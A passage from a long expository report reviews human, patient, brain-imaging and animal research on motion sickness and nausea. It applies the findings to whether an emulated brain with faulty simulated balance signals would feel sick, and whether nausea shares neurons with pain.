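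Sailors, astronauts and the residents of the rotating room are more informative because they could not leave at will. Most of them recovered anyway, so recovery evidently does not require an exit. But all of them could reduce the mismatch. A seasick passenger can lie down with closed eyes, an astronaut can avoid head movements, and a resident of the room could sit still. Sleep also interrupted their discomfort every night, and it may help the brain keep what it learned during the day. An emulation in the virtual room could also get relief by sitting still and closing its eyes if the fault was a missing signal. If the software instead sent a false signal of tumbling even when the head was at rest, keeping still would not help.

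The few per cent of people who never adapt at sea would provide the best evidence on lasting nausea, but they usually go ashore within weeks, and their records end there. We therefore can't conclude that nausea always fades eventually. In a typical brain, a steady mismatch would probably stop causing most of its nausea within days, or within a few weeks if it was as severe as life at 10 revolutions per minute. The records don't show how long nausea could last in an emulation of someone who doesn't adapt and has no way to escape the mismatch.

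## Patients and brain scans: nausea without balance organs and without pain

Meningitis, certain antibiotics and other causes can destroy the balance organs in both ears. People who have lost these organs resemble an emulation that has no inner ear and so receives no balance signal, not even the resting one.

### A storm in the North Atlantic

*Symptomatology Under Storm Conditions in the North Atlantic in Control Subjects* (Kennedy, Graybiel and colleagues, 1965) describes an experiment in which ten men without working balance organs and 20 men with normal ones went to sea on a small ship that rolled heavily. The crossing from Nova Scotia to the island of St. Pierre was calm, so the party waited there for a storm. The return took 28 hours, at first in waves that the researchers estimated at 40 feet (12 metres). The researchers had planned to measure blood pressure but were incapacitated.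 Fifteen of the 20 men with normal balance organs vomited and the other five felt moderately or severely ill, although nine of the 20 had a record of resisting motion sickness.

None of the other ten men had typical seasickness. One reported gas in his stomach, and another a tight throat and slight nausea, which he later described as "cerebral" rather than a feeling in the gut. If the balance organs made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 15 men who vomited were among the 20 with normal ones.

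The ten men were extremely anxious on the first evening. They refused to go to sleep, secured themselves to chairs and tried to play cards. Kennedy and colleagues argue that if fear alone could cause seasickness, these men would have had it. Fear may still make the sickness worse in people who are already susceptible.

Kennedy and colleagues also list earlier tests in aerobatic aircraft, the Pensacola rotating room and weightless flight, none of which gave people without balance organs typical motion sickness. Miller (1969), in *Motion sickness susceptibility under weightless and hypergravity conditions generated by parabolic flight*, found no symptoms in five more people without balance organs. Of 12 people with normal ears who moved their heads while weightless, five had severe symptoms.

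All these people were physically moving, unlike the emulation in the virtual room. Cheung, Howard and Money (1991), in *Visually-induced sickness in normal and bilaterally labyrinthine-defective subjects*, kept people still and moved only what they saw. Each participant's head was at the centre of a rotating sphere, three metres across and lined with dots. Nine people with normal ears had symptoms in 21 of 27 trials. Six people without balance organs had no symptoms when the sphere rolled or pitched. So even sickness caused only by what people see seems to need an inner ear, as Oman's model implies. In that model, the moving image makes the brain expect an inner-ear signal that never comes.

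This result is hard to explain with the rival theories. The patients' eyes could still follow the dots, so they should have become ill too if eye strain was the cause. If the cause was unstable posture, they should have been sicker than anyone, because people without balance organs stand and walk badly. On Kennedy and colleagues' balance tests, nearly all of the ten men's scores were in the lowest one per cent. Riccio and Stoffregen could reply that such people have had years to find new ways of staying upright, but a rolling deck in the dark would have disrupted most of those.

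Years of practice are also a problem for the conflict theory. A man who lost his balance organs to meningitis as a child has long since stopped expecting signals from them. An emulation of an adult with normal ears would still expect them, so the patients' immunity can't show that suddenly losing the signals would be harmless. But it suggests that a brain can become immune to the sickness without regaining the signals.

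### How complete the immunity is

Researchers still often describe these patients as immune, though some experiments have found exceptions. *Impact of vestibular dysfunction studies on space flight health challenges*, an editorial from December 2025, suggests that the patients would have an advantage in space.

Murdin, Chamberlain and colleagues (2014), in *Motion sickness in migraine and vestibular disorders*, turned people on a tilted chair at 72 degrees per second until they felt moderate nausea or 20 minutes had passed. All eight patients whose balance organs had failed on both sides lasted the full 20 minutes. Three of them had no symptoms, but the other five had at least early ones. All 48 other participants had symptoms. Murdin and colleagues suggest that some otolith function may have survived, which the usual tests could miss because they mainly check the canals. Sight could also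 explain the five patients' symptoms, since the room was lit.

Patients with partial damage are not immune. *Labyrinthine lesions and motion sickness susceptibility* (2007) describes people with damage in both ears whose vestibulo-ocular reflex still had a normal gain, but who had lost most of the brainstem's ability to prolong the canals' signal, which researchers call velocity storage. They rolled their heads from side to side in a turning chair and averaged 39.8 movements before the nausea became intolerable, compared with 13.7 for people with normal ears. Across all participants, those whose brainstems prolonged the signal most got sick soonest (a correlation of 0.94 in magnitude), while reflex gain made no difference. A normal gain in an emulation would show that its simulated canals were working, but not how easily it would get sick.

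In people without balance organs, moving the head may also bring back some of the sickness that a moving picture alone does not cause. Johnson, Sunahara and Landolt (1999), in *Importance of the vestibular system in visually induced nausea and self-vection*, had people nod while a scene moved around them. Nausea was more common in the 15 people with normal ears than in the 18 who had lost one inner ear to surgery or the six who had lost both. Maruta (2024), in *On labyrinthine function loss, motion sickness immunity, and velocity storage*, interprets the same experiment as evidence that losing balance organs did not change susceptibility. On either reading, people without balance organs apparently can feel sick when they move their heads in a moving scene, as an emulation that walked about would constantly do.

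With their heads still, the patients who had lost both inner ears felt the illusion of self-motion sooner and more strongly than the others. Cheung's patients did not get sick from a moving scene, so a vivid illusion of movement is evidently not enough to cause nausea. The illusion can also occur without sight. Maruta cites an experiment in which people without balance organs stepped round on a turning floor in the dark. They stayed in one place but felt that they were going in a circle, and their eyes moved accordingly. Moving its virtual legs might similarly make the emulation feel that it was walking, even without input from its inner ear.

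For some kinds of real motion, losing either the canals or the otoliths is enough to prevent sickness. Maruta describes squirrel monkeys that stopped getting sick in a rotating cage after losing only their otoliths, and others that stopped after losing only their canals. This sickness seems to come from the way the brain combines the two signals. But these animals had lost an organ, whereas simulated canals that kept sending a resting signal would still give the brain something to combine with the signal from working otoliths.

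Switching off an emulation's inner ear, rather than simulating it badly, might spare it nausea but still leave its body miserable to use. *Vestibular compensation* (Özgirgin, Mostafa and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who have lost balance function in both inner ears have no symptoms while they sit or lie still, but when they walk, the world seems to bounce with each step. About 91 per cent report imbalance and 42 per cent have falls.

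### When one ear falls silent

Suddenly losing the function of one inner ear causes much more nausea than having lost both. In vestibular neuritis, for example, one vestibular nerve stops working properly, often within hours. The patient has violent vertigo, nausea and vomiting even while lying still, because the vestibular nerves normally fire even when the head is still.

When the head turns right, the nerve from the right horizontal canal fires faster and the nerve from the left one fires more slowly. Let r be the resting rate, k the change in rate for each degree per second, and ω the speed of the turn. The two nerves then fire at r + kω and r − kω, and the difference between them is

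(r + kω) − (r − kω) = 2kω.

If the left nerve falls silent while the head is still, the difference is r − 0 = r. To the brain, this looks like a turn to the right at a speed of

ω = r / 2k.

Özgirgin and colleagues give a resting rate of about 90 impulses per second. If k is 0.5, the false turn's speed is 90/(2 × 0.5) = 90 degrees per second, or a full turn every four seconds.

Recordings from monkeys support the resting rate. *Neural substrates, dynamics and thresholds of galvanic vestibular stimulation* reports on 119 canal nerve fibres, in which regularly firing fibres averaged 111 impulses per second and irregular ones 96. *Neuronal variability and tuning are balanced to optimize naturalistic self-motion coding* gives 102 and 94. These rates would make the false turn slightly faster, at 94 to 111 degrees per second.

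The value of k is less certain. Sadeghi, Chacron and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Variability, Detection Thresholds, and Information Transmission in the Vestibular System*, found that fibres respond more strongly the more rapidly the head turns back and forth, so no single value is right for every movement. The false turn would be 180 degrees per second if k were 0.25, and 45 degrees per second if k were 1, which is still a fast turn.

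The false signal doesn't fade as the signal from a steady real turn does. Real canals have a time constant of about four seconds, so they could sustain a signal of 90 degrees per second only if the turn accelerated by 90/4 = 22.5 degrees per second every second. After a minute, the person would be spinning at 1,350 degrees per second, or nearly four turns every second. No ordinary movement produces such a signal, and signals from the eyes, neck and otoliths all conflict with it.

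Patients' eyes drift far more slowly than the calculation suggests. In *Weak nystagmus in the dark persists for months*, the drift was under three degrees per second in 36 per cent of patients at the acute stage, even in the dark. Many patients lose only part of the nerve's function, and the brain starts to correct the imbalance early. The calculation is best read as the size of the error before any correction.

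If the software for both of a virtual body's inner ears crashed, the difference between the two sides would be 0 − 0 = 0, the same as at rest. If only the left one crashed, the emulation would feel a violent spin even while keeping still. A designer who could not repair the left ear quickly would do better to switch off the right one too, or to send the left one's normal resting rate.

### How people recover from one-sided loss

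Symptoms present at rest generally clear up within days to weeks, according to *Optimizing Vestibular Rehabilitation*. Unsteadiness and blurred vision during movement recover more slowly and often incompletely. Nausea and vomiting usually occur in the early, severe stage.

At first, the brain mostly rebalances the two sides. The cerebellum damps the vestibular nucleus on the healthy side, and neurons on the damaged side gradually regain their resting activity, although the nerve that used to drive them is still silent. The spinning therefore fades without any repair to the ear. Later, the brain relies more on vision and on sensation from the neck and the soles of the feet. Özgirgin and colleagues recommend starting active exercises as soon as possible, and *Vestibular rehabilitation improves spontaneous nystagmus normalization in patients with acute unilateral vestibulopathy* found that rehabilitation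 helped eye drift return to normal.

The brain's correction is not quite perfect. Patients' eyes stopped drifting within about a week as long as they had something to look at. In the dark, most patients still had a weak drift months later, and the longest case in that study was 409 days after the loss. They had recovered well enough to live normally despite the remaining drift.

One healthy inner ear is enough for a person to get motion sick. In Murdin and colleagues' experiment, neuritis in one ear did not protect recovered patients against motion sickness. Five of the 12 rated themselves more susceptible than before the illness, and five rated themselves less susceptible.

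All this assumes that the damage stays the same. In Ménière's disease, the function of an inner ear fluctuates, and patients can have attacks of vertigo and vomiting for years. The brain cannot settle on a correction because the error keeps changing. These attacks are the best human evidence that nausea from faulty balance signals could recur indefinitely.

Restoring a signal is also disruptive at first. Vestibular implants stimulate the nerve with electrical pulses, typically in one ear only. *Restoring vestibular function during natural self-motion* gives their usual baseline rate as 100 to 150 pulses per second, which the implant raises or lowers as the head turns. A brain that has adapted to the missing signal interprets this baseline as a new imbalance, and the patient's eyes drift until the brain adapts again.

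### Nausea before the headache

Nausea and pain often occur together in migraine, but in about a quarter of patients the nausea comes first. Maniyar, Sprenger and colleagues (2014), in *The origin of nausea in migraine*, scanned patients' brains before the pain began. Once pain begins, it could plausibly cause nausea, because the nerves that carry head pain connect to the nucleus of the solitary tract.

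Researchers triggered migraines with an infusion of nitroglycerin and measured blood flow in the brain with positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer. Ten patients had usable scans from the period when they had early symptoms, such as tiredness or a stiff neck, but no headache. Three of the ten felt nauseous. These three had more activity than the other seven in the upper back part of the medulla, where the nucleus of the solitary tract lies, and in the periaqueductal grey, an area of the midbrain.

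Three patients is a very small sample, and the statistics were lenient. Maniyar and colleagues looked for peaks of activity in the brainstem, then corrected for chance only within five millimetres of each peak. The drug had given the patients a mild headache earlier that day, which lasted about 23 minutes and ended before the scans. It might also have caused some of the nausea directly.

The order of events still shows, without relying on the scans, that people can be nauseous while nothing hurts, so removing pain would leave at least this nausea untouched. The scans showed activity in the periaqueductal grey, which is best known for controlling pain, so activity in a "pain area" evidently doesn't mean that somebody is in pain.

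### People born without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain would be a stronger test, since they have never felt pain. In one form of the condition, both copies of the gene SCN9A are faulty. The gene codes for a sodium channel that pain fibres need in order to fire, and people without a working channel can break a bone or burn a hand without noticing. They usually can't smell either, because the nerves of the nose need the same channel.

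If nausea depended on pain fibres, people born unable to feel pain should never feel sick. Standard descriptions of their condition mention that they cannot smell, but not that they never feel nausea. This is only weak evidence that they can feel sick, because doctors treating a child's unnoticed fractures have little reason to ask about car sickness. A session on a rotating chair would directly test whether they get motion sick.

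A related inherited disorder, familial dysautonomia, shows more clearly that reduced pain doesn't prevent nausea. People who have it feel much less pain and heat from their skin, yet many have repeated crises of nausea, retching and vomiting, with surges in blood pressure. They are an imperfect test, because their internal organs can still hurt and the crises come from disturbed control of those organs rather than from motion.

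Both disorders affect mainly the nerves outside the brain. The equivalent in an emulation would be body software that never activates the simulated pain receptors. The disorders can't show what would happen if someone altered the brain model itself, where a relay might carry both pain and nausea.

### Nausea that begins in the brain

Damage to the brainstem can cause nausea even when the senses work normally. In *Refractory Nausea and Vomiting Due to Central Nervous System Injury*, Stoica, Hogge and Theeler (2025) describe two women who developed nausea and vomiting after operations for tumours in the cerebellum. They attribute both cases to damage in or near the area postrema.

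The first woman, aged 35, had nausea that ordinary antiemetics controlled for two months. By the fourth month they no longer worked, and she was vomiting without warning, sometimes with vertigo. Several other drug combinations helped only partly or briefly. A combination that doctors normally give for nausea from chemotherapy then stopped her symptoms within a week. She tapered off all her antiemetics over the next four months and eventually stayed well without them.

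The second woman, aged 26, vomited at least twice on most days and lost 14 kilograms in a month, but had no nausea or vertigo during the attacks. The same combination almost stopped them. Two patients without a comparison group can't prove that the drug caused the improvement, especially since the first was also recovering from surgery. But the second case confirms that vomiting can occur without nausea, although nausea without vomiting is more usual.

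Stoica and colleagues suggest that the area postrema normally inhibits the vomiting circuits, and that damage to it removes this inhibition. If so, a scanning error in a few cubic millimetres of the lower brainstem could make an emulation feel sick, or keep trying to vomit, even if its virtual body and inner-ear software had no faults.

Electrical stimulation of the brain can also produce nausea. In 1955, Penfield and Faulk reported on patients who were awake during epilepsy surgery while surgeons stimulated the insula, a fold of cortex behind the temples. Some felt sensations in the stomach, including nausea. Maniyar and colleagues cite work in which stimulating parts of the hypothalamus, the thalamus, the amygdala or the hippocampus caused vomiting. In these cases neither the gut nor the inner ear had to send any unusual signal.

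In 2012, Mazzola and colleagues reviewed more than 4,000 stimulations of the cortex in people with epilepsy and found that only about 1 per cent caused pain. The painful sites were all in the back of the insula and the cortex next to it. In 2008, Catenoix and colleagues had linked vomiting during seizures to the front of the insula. Pain and vomiting may therefore depend on different parts of the insula, although the patients all had epilepsy and surgeons placed electrodes only where treatment required them.

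### Scanning people while they feel sick

People in a brain scanner have to keep their heads still, so researchers use moving images to study motion sickness there. In 2013, Napadow and colleagues showed moving stripes to volunteers, who pressed a button each time their nausea got worse. Just before each increase, activity rose in the amygdala, the putamen and the upper back part of the pons. Afterwards, a wider set of areas stayed active, including the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal lobes. The timing separates activity that might lead to nausea from activity that might be a reaction to it.

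Farmer and colleagues showed a nauseating video to 98 people in 2015 and scanned 28 people while they watched it. Those who were sensitive to nausea had less activity in the left anterior cingulate cortex. Their nausea scores also correlated with activity in the left frontal lobe and in a visual area at the back of the brain, so the two experiments agree only partly. People who feel sick may also look at the video differently, breathe differently or worry about vomiting in the scanner, all of which affect the scan.

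The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex are also among the areas that respond most reliably to pain. This overlap doesn't show that nausea and pain share a mechanism, or that dulling one would dull the other. In 2016, Salomons and colleagues scanned two people with congenital insensitivity to pain while giving them stimuli that would normally hurt. The usual "pain" areas became active, although neither person felt pain. These areas seem to respond to anything that draws attention, including nausea.

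Scans are also far too coarse to show whether nausea and pain share neurons. Functional scanners measure blood flow or oxygen in small blocks of tissue. At roughly 25,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a block of cortex three millimetres on each side contains about 675,000 neurons. If nausea activated 5 per cent of them and pain activated a different 5 per cent, the block would light up equally in both scans. Researchers then usually blur the images and average them over several people, which merges neighbouring groups of neurons even more. Maniyar and colleagues used a blurring filter eight millimetres wide, and they caution that PET cannot cleanly separate one small brainstem nucleus from the next.

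Patterns across many blocks can sometimes distinguish experiences that a single block cannot. In 2014, Woo and colleagues compared painful heat with the distress of looking at a photograph of a former partner. Both activated some of the same regions, but the fine patterns inside those regions differed enough for a computer to tell them apart. A similar comparison of nausea and pain in the same people would be more informative than a list of shared regions. But different patterns could still include some of the same cells, and an emulation's designers would need to know which ones before altering the brain model to relieve pain.

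## Animal experiments: the path from the inner ear to nausea

Unlike brain scans, experiments on mice can show whether nausea and pain use the same neurons, because researchers can switch a single type of cell on or off and see what changes. But mice cannot say how they feel, and they cannot vomit. According to *No Gain No Pain*, a paper on motion sickness in mice, rodents lack the parts of the brainstem that produce vomiting. Researchers have to infer nausea from other signs, each of which can be misleading.

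### Signs of nausea in animals

The usual sign of nausea in animals is conditioned flavour avoidance, in which an animal later refuses a flavour it tasted just before falling ill. In *Area Postrema Cell Types that Mediate Nausea-Associated Behaviors*, Zhang, Kaye and colleagues (2021) gave thirsty mice sweetened water that smelled of cherry or grape, then immediately gave them the treatment being tested. Two days later the mice could choose between the two flavours. A mouse that spent 20 of 100 seconds on the flavour it had drunk before the treatment would score 0.2, and one with no preference would score 0.5. A low score suggests that the treatment made the mouse feel ill. People learn similar aversions, such as to foods they ate before chemotherapy.

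Flavour avoidance and illness don't always go together. Fox, Corcoran and Brizzee (1990), in *Conditioned taste aversion and motion sickness in cats and squirrel monkeys*, point out that amphetamine causes avoidance at doses that produce no other sign of sickness, while some poisons that plainly make animals ill do not cause it. Cats and squirrel monkeys can vomit, so Fox and colleagues could compare vomiting and avoidance in the same animals. In those that had undergone brain surgery, one occurred without the other in 50 per cent of cases after the first pairing and 30 per cent after the last. In nearly all of the cases after the last pairing, the animal avoided the flavour but had not vomited. These animals may have felt sick without vomiting, or avoidance may not require nausea.

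In rats, learning to avoid a taste after motion also seems to depend on the stomach. Fox and McKenna (1988), in *Conditioned Taste Aversion Induced by Motion Is Prevented by Selective Vagotomy*, cut the stomach's branches of the vagus nerve in one group of rats and spun them for half an hour after they drank a vinegar solution. After three such sessions, these rats still drank as much vinegar as before, while intact rats drank much less. But Sutton, Fox and Daunton (1988), in *Role of the Area Postrema in Three Putative Measures of Motion Sickness*, cite older experiments in which motion made animals vomit even after surgeons had removed their abdominal organs. The intact rats may have learned from an upset stomach caused by motion, rather than from nausea that came directly from the inner ear. The surgery also cut the nerve's signals to the stomach, so the result may not depend on sensation.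 An emulated rat without a simulated gut might therefore keep drinking the vinegar even if motion nauseated it.

A fall in body temperature is easier to measure. Both mice and people cool during sickening motion, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Motion sickness brain circuit may provide new options for treating obesity*. Motion-sick people also prefer cooler surroundings, according to *Thermoregulatory correlates of nausea in rats and musk shrews*. But a reflex could also cool an animal that felt well. In *VGLUT2-expressing neurons in the vestibular nuclear complex mediate gravitational stress-induced hypothermia*, mice in a centrifuge at twice normal gravity cooled because their otoliths triggered a drop in heat production. According to the same paper, it is hard to tell whether such mice are motion sick.

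Reduced activity is a weaker sign of nausea, because an animal that has just stopped spinning may be dizzy or badly coordinated. Sutton and colleagues found that rats drank less after rotation, but 90 minutes of rotation did not reduce drinking more than 30 minutes did. They also tested whether sick rats defecate more, but the number of droppings rose with time in the box whether or not it turned, so it probably reflected stress. Loss of appetite is ambiguous too. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, killing a group of brainstem cells stopped a diabetes drug from causing flavour avoidance, but the drug still made the mice eat less.

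Sick rats and mice also eat things that are not food, such as clay, which is called pica. *No Gain No Pain* treats pica as the rodent counterpart of vomiting and reports that it needs working balance organs. Musk shrews, which are small insect-eating mammals, do vomit. *Understanding vestibular-related physiological functions could provide clues on adapting* describes an experiment in which musk shrews vomited about 14 times in ten minutes at twice normal gravity, but not at all after researchers destroyed their balance organs. This is consistent with the ten men staying well in the Atlantic storm, and suggests that people and small mammals share the first stage of the pathway.

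### Cells that detect poison, and cells that restrain them

The area postrema was long the leading candidate for the next stage. Its neurons can detect substances in the blood. Zhang and colleagues sorted these neurons by their active genes into seven types, four that excite other cells and three that inhibit them. To find out what the excitatory types do, the researchers used a virus to put an artificial receptor into one type at a time, so that a drug could activate only those cells.

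Mice learned to avoid a flavour if researchers switched on either of two types of excitatory neuron in the area postrema just after the mice drank it. One of these types carries GFRAL, the receptor for a hormone that damaged or stressed tissues release. Switching on a third type, which carries the receptor for a hormone involved in appetite, did not make mice avoid the flavour. Activity in the area postrema is therefore not always unpleasant.

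The researchers then killed the GFRAL cells. The mice no longer learned to avoid flavours paired with a bacterial toxin or with lithium chloride, a salt that makes animals ill. They still avoided a flavour paired with the chemotherapy drug cisplatin, even when the researchers killed a larger group of cells that included the GFRAL type, so some poisons evidently have another route into the brain.

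*A brainstem circuit for nausea suppression* (Zhang, Vincelette and colleagues, 2022) examined the inhibitory neurons. Switching them on had no effect on flavour preference by itself, but it abolished the avoidance that lithium chloride normally causes. One inhibitory type responds to GIP, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. In slices of brain tissue, GIP inhibited 8 of 13 GFRAL cells but few of the other excitatory cells. Normal mice that received GIP 20 minutes before a poison didn't learn to avoid the flavour. The area postrema thus contains neurons that suppress nausea. A faithful brain model would need to include them, because an emulation without them might react too strongly to any simulated poison.

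These findings all came from artificial stimulation, surgery or tissue slices. *Functional segregation of body-brain signals in the area postrema* (López-Cruz, Figueredo Burgos and colleagues, 2026) reports the first recordings from these cells in behaving animals, made through an optical fibre. As expected, the GFRAL cells became active within minutes of an injection of lithium chloride. But they became just as active when hungry mice drank a fat emulsion (3.5 on a standardised scale, compared with 3.4 for lithium chloride). The mice showed no distress and drank as much fat in the fourth session as in the first, so it presumably did not make them ill. When the researchers silenced the cells, the mice drank more fat, which suggests that the cells normally help to end a fatty meal. Sugar activated the inhibitory GIP-sensitive cells instead.

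These results are a reason not to infer nausea from the activity of "nausea cells" alone, in a mouse or in an emulation. The same activity can accompany poisoning or a rich meal, so what the animal feels must depend partly on what other cells are doing.

### Motion sickness without the area postrema

For decades, researchers thought the area postrema was also necessary for motion sickness. Their evidence was that destroying it had protected some dogs (Wang and Chinn, 1954) and squirrel monkeys (Brizzee and colleagues, 1980) from vomiting during motion. One proposed explanation was that motion releases a chemical into the fluid around the brain, and that the area postrema detects it as it would a poison.

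Borison and Borison (1986), in *Motion sickness reflex arc bypasses the area postrema in cats*, put ten cats whose area postrema had been removed on a platform that moved up and down on springs. Five of the cats had never had a motion test before the surgery, and all five got sick. The other five had been susceptible beforehand, and four of them still were. The fifth became immune, and it had more damage to the surrounding tissue than the other cats. As a group, the operated cats were more susceptible than normal ones. If the surgeon removed all of the area postrema, even one sick cat shows that motion sickness doesn't require it, though ten cats are too few to estimate how common sickness is.

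Fox and colleagues checked this with drugs. Xylazine makes cats vomit by acting on the area postrema, and none of the ten operated cats vomited after an injection, though every intact cat did at least once. The researchers then exposed eight of the operated cats to vertical motion. Four vomited, and the group as a whole learned to avoid the chocolate milk they had drunk beforehand. In a parallel experiment, four of seven operated squirrel monkeys vomited during rotation, compared with four of five intact ones. The operated monkeys also learned to avoid a flavour paired with rotation, but not one paired with lithium chloride.

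Half of those cats did not vomit, although similar motion had made them vomit before the surgery, so the operation may have weakened the response to motion in some animals. In *Motion-induced sickness following bilateral ablation of area postrema in squirrel monkeys* (1986), Wilpizeski, Lowry and Goldman gave their monkeys more opportunity to get sick by rotating them for two hours a day for ten days. Every monkey, with or without an area postrema, vomited on at least two of those days.

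The results in rats were similar, although the experiments measured flavour avoidance. Sutton and colleagues examined the rats' brains afterwards and kept only the data from the 38 in which the area postrema was completely gone. Lithium chloride no longer caused avoidance in these rats, but rotation on a tilted platform caused it as strongly as in intact rats, and the avoidance took longer to wear off.

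A difference between species can't explain the disagreement with the early work, because studies on both sides used squirrel monkeys. In *A misconception of motion sickness leads to false therapeutic expectations* (1985), Borison suggested that the earlier surgeons had accidentally destroyed, along with the area postrema, a nearby structure that motion sickness does require. The one immune cat had damaged tissue around the area postrema, which supports this. Borison could not identify the structure, but the nucleus of the solitary tract is an obvious candidate because it lies next to the area postrema and receives signals from the balance organs.

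It now seems settled that motion sickness does not require the area postrema, a brain region that detects many poisons. Deleting it from a brain model would protect an emulation from nausea caused by some simulated poisons but do little to prevent nausea caused by a faulty inner ear.

### Sickness without movement

Mouse experiments have traced several routes from the vestibular nuclei. Machuca Márquez, Sánchez-Benito and colleagues (2023), in *Vestibular CCK signaling drives motion sickness-like behavior in mice*, tested different groups of cells in these nuclei. According to ScienceAlert, silencing the excitatory cells prevented signs of sickness in mice that were spun, and activating them produced those signs in mice that were not.

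The second result matters most for an emulation. The mice showed signs of illness although nothing had moved them, so activity in the right cells was enough to produce those signs, whatever had caused the activity.

Much of the effect came from a smaller group of cells that contain cholecystokinin (CCK), a signalling molecule that the gut also uses. These cells send fibres to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay higher in the brainstem. Stimulating this connection was enough to make mice avoid a new food, and a drug that blocks one type of CCK receptor prevented the avoidance. The Scientist's *The culprits behind motion sickness* reports that mice given such a drug also moved normally, so it had not simply sedated them.

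The fall in temperature takes a related path. Tu, Fang and colleagues, in *Vestibular neurons link motion sickness, behavioural thermoregulation and metabolic balance in mice*, found excitatory cells in one part of the medial vestibular nucleus that respond to motion. Switching them on cooled the mice through a connection to the lateral parabrachial nucleus, and blocking that connection stopped motion from cooling them. When the researchers silenced the cells for a long time, mice on a fattening diet did not become obese, although they ate as much as before. Removing these cells from a brain emulation to prevent motion sickness would therefore also change how its body used energy, if the simulated body had a metabolism.

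### Separate routes for movement and malaise

The most detailed map comes from Wan and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments also found sickness-producing cells in the vestibular nuclei. They restrained each mouse, shielded its eyes and spun it for 40 seconds at five times normal gravity. Afterwards the mice tumbled, ate little and moved little, and their body temperature fell by an average of 3.55 °C.

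To find the cells responsible, Wan and colleagues made four types of vestibular cell sensitive to light and switched on each type in five mice. Cells that contain the protein cerebellin-2 had the strongest effect. During five seconds of light, the mice turned their heads through a total of 416 degrees and scored 9 out of 15 on a scale of motion-sickness symptoms. Killing these cells reduced the symptoms after real rotation and improved the mice's appetite. The cerebellin-2 cells and the CCK cells overlap by only about 4 per cent.

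One output of the cerebellin-2 cells goes to the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain area that was active in Maniyar's nauseated migraine patients. Stimulating this output made mice spin through 279 degrees in five seconds. When the researchers killed the cells that project there, mice circled less after rotation but ate no more than before. Another output goes to the nucleus of the solitary tract. Stimulating it caused no comparable movement, but the mice later avoided the flavour they had drunk before the stimulation. The avoidance was weaker if the researchers inhibited the parabrachial nucleus at the same time, so the signal probably passes through it. Only 3.2 per cent of the labelled cells projected to both the periaqueductal grey and the nucleus of the solitary tract.

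| Cells | Target | Effect of switching them on | Effect of blocking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFRAL cells in the area postrema | Parabrachial nucleus, among others | Flavour avoidance | No avoidance after lithium chloride |
| Vestibular CCK cells | Parabrachial nucleus | Flavour avoidance | Drug against a CCK receptor prevents avoidance |
| Tu's motion-sensitive vestibular cells | Side of the parabrachial nucleus | Falling temperature | Motion no longer cools the mouse |
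| Cerebellin-2 cells, first group | Periaqueductal grey | Spinning, and some flavour avoidance | Less circling, same loss of appetite |
| Cerebellin-2 cells, second group | Nucleus of the solitary tract | Flavour avoidance | Weaker avoidance when the parabrachial nucleus is inhibited |

This division is not strict. Stimulating the route to the periaqueductal grey also caused flavour avoidance in a group of six mice, although the paper's discussion states that it did not. Wan and colleagues suggest that the spinning interfered with the mice's drinking. Alternatively, the spinning may have stimulated their balance organs and made them motion sick. Wan and colleagues also allow that the circling may be a reaction to dizziness rather than a direct command to turn. The stimulation was on one side only, so it may have had the same effect as losing one inner ear.

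If the separation holds in people, an emulation could stagger and lose its orientation without feeling sick, or sit still and feel very sick. An engineer who monitored only the virtual body's movements would miss the second case.

### Force or false expectation?

A centrifuge at 5 g poorly imitates an ordinary mismatch. Wan and colleagues call their method a model of strong vestibular stimulation, and the cerebellin-2 cells responded more as the force rose from 0.05 to 0.5 to 5 g. In the virtual room, by contrast, the emulation's inner ear signals too little motion. The experiment does not show that the cells would respond when the brain expects a signal and none arrives, which is the case that matters most for sensory conflict theory.

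One part of the study suggests that expectation matters. Some mice heard three seconds of quiet noise just before each rotation began and again just before it ended. After several days they circled less than mice that got no warning, and by the tenth day they also ate more. Noise at random times did not help, and the benefit disappeared on the eleventh day, when the researchers left out the warning. The cerebellin-2 cells responded less to the same rotation when the warning came first.

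The force was the same in each case, so these cells respond to more than force. The warning worked through inhibitory cells in the central amygdala, a region involved in learning which signals matter. When the researchers silenced the connection from there to the vestibular nuclei, the warning stopped helping. The warning's benefit is similar to the one drivers have over passengers, but it doesn't come from subtracting a copy of a motor command. The warning noise signalled when the motion would change, but not what the mice's inner ears would register. It also did not prevent the fall in temperature.

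If an emulation's virtual inner ear cut out from time to time, a warning tone before each failure might soften the effects and would be easy to add. But the warned mice still got sick, so the tone would be a stopgap until someone repaired the software.

### Ten days of rotation

Wan and colleagues spun some mice once a day for ten days. For the first five days, the mice tumbled and moved backwards after each session. From the sixth day, they instead circled for 10 to 20 seconds and then became inactive for much longer. The researchers interpret this change as habituation, the fading of sickness with repeated exposure.

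The other signs don't fit that interpretation well. On the tenth day, although their movements had changed, the mice still ate less than mice that had not been spun, and their temperature still fell after each session. If these signs reflect nausea, better balance is not good evidence that an animal has stopped feeling sick.

This experiment does not show that an emulation's nausea would last more than ten days. The mice were in motion for only 400 seconds in total, which gave them little time to adapt to a force that people rarely experience outside a fighter aircraft. In the earlier work at twice normal gravity, training the vestibular cells beforehand could prevent the fall in temperature, so this response can adapt under other conditions. Longer exposure to a mild, steady mismatch would be a better test, ideally with flavour avoidance measured on several different days.

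### Alarm neurons shared by pain and nausea

The routes from poison and from motion come close together in the parabrachial nucleus. Some of its neurons contain calcitonin gene-related peptide (CGRP), a signalling molecule. Zhang and colleagues found that the fibres of the GFRAL cells end close to these neurons, while the area postrema cells that don't cause avoidance mostly connect elsewhere. Machuca Márquez and colleagues found that input from the vestibular CCK cells activates the CGRP neurons, and they think this is probably how that input produces avoidance.

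Carter and colleagues had tested the CGRP neurons in 2015. Switching them on after a mouse tasted a new flavour made it avoid that flavour, even without poison. Silencing them weakened the avoidance caused by lithium chloride. In the same year, Han and colleagues showed that these neurons also carry pain signals to the amygdala. Silencing them reduced mice's reactions to painful shocks and their memory of where the danger was. Stimulating them made mice freeze and learn to fear a sound, even though nothing had hurt them.

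These results could still have come from two sets of CGRP neurons side by side, one for pain and one for nausea. Campos and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by recording from individual cells. Most responded to shock, heat and itch, and also to a bacterial toxin that makes mice ill. This is good evidence that pain and sickness share neurons, although a toxin caused the sickness rather than motion.

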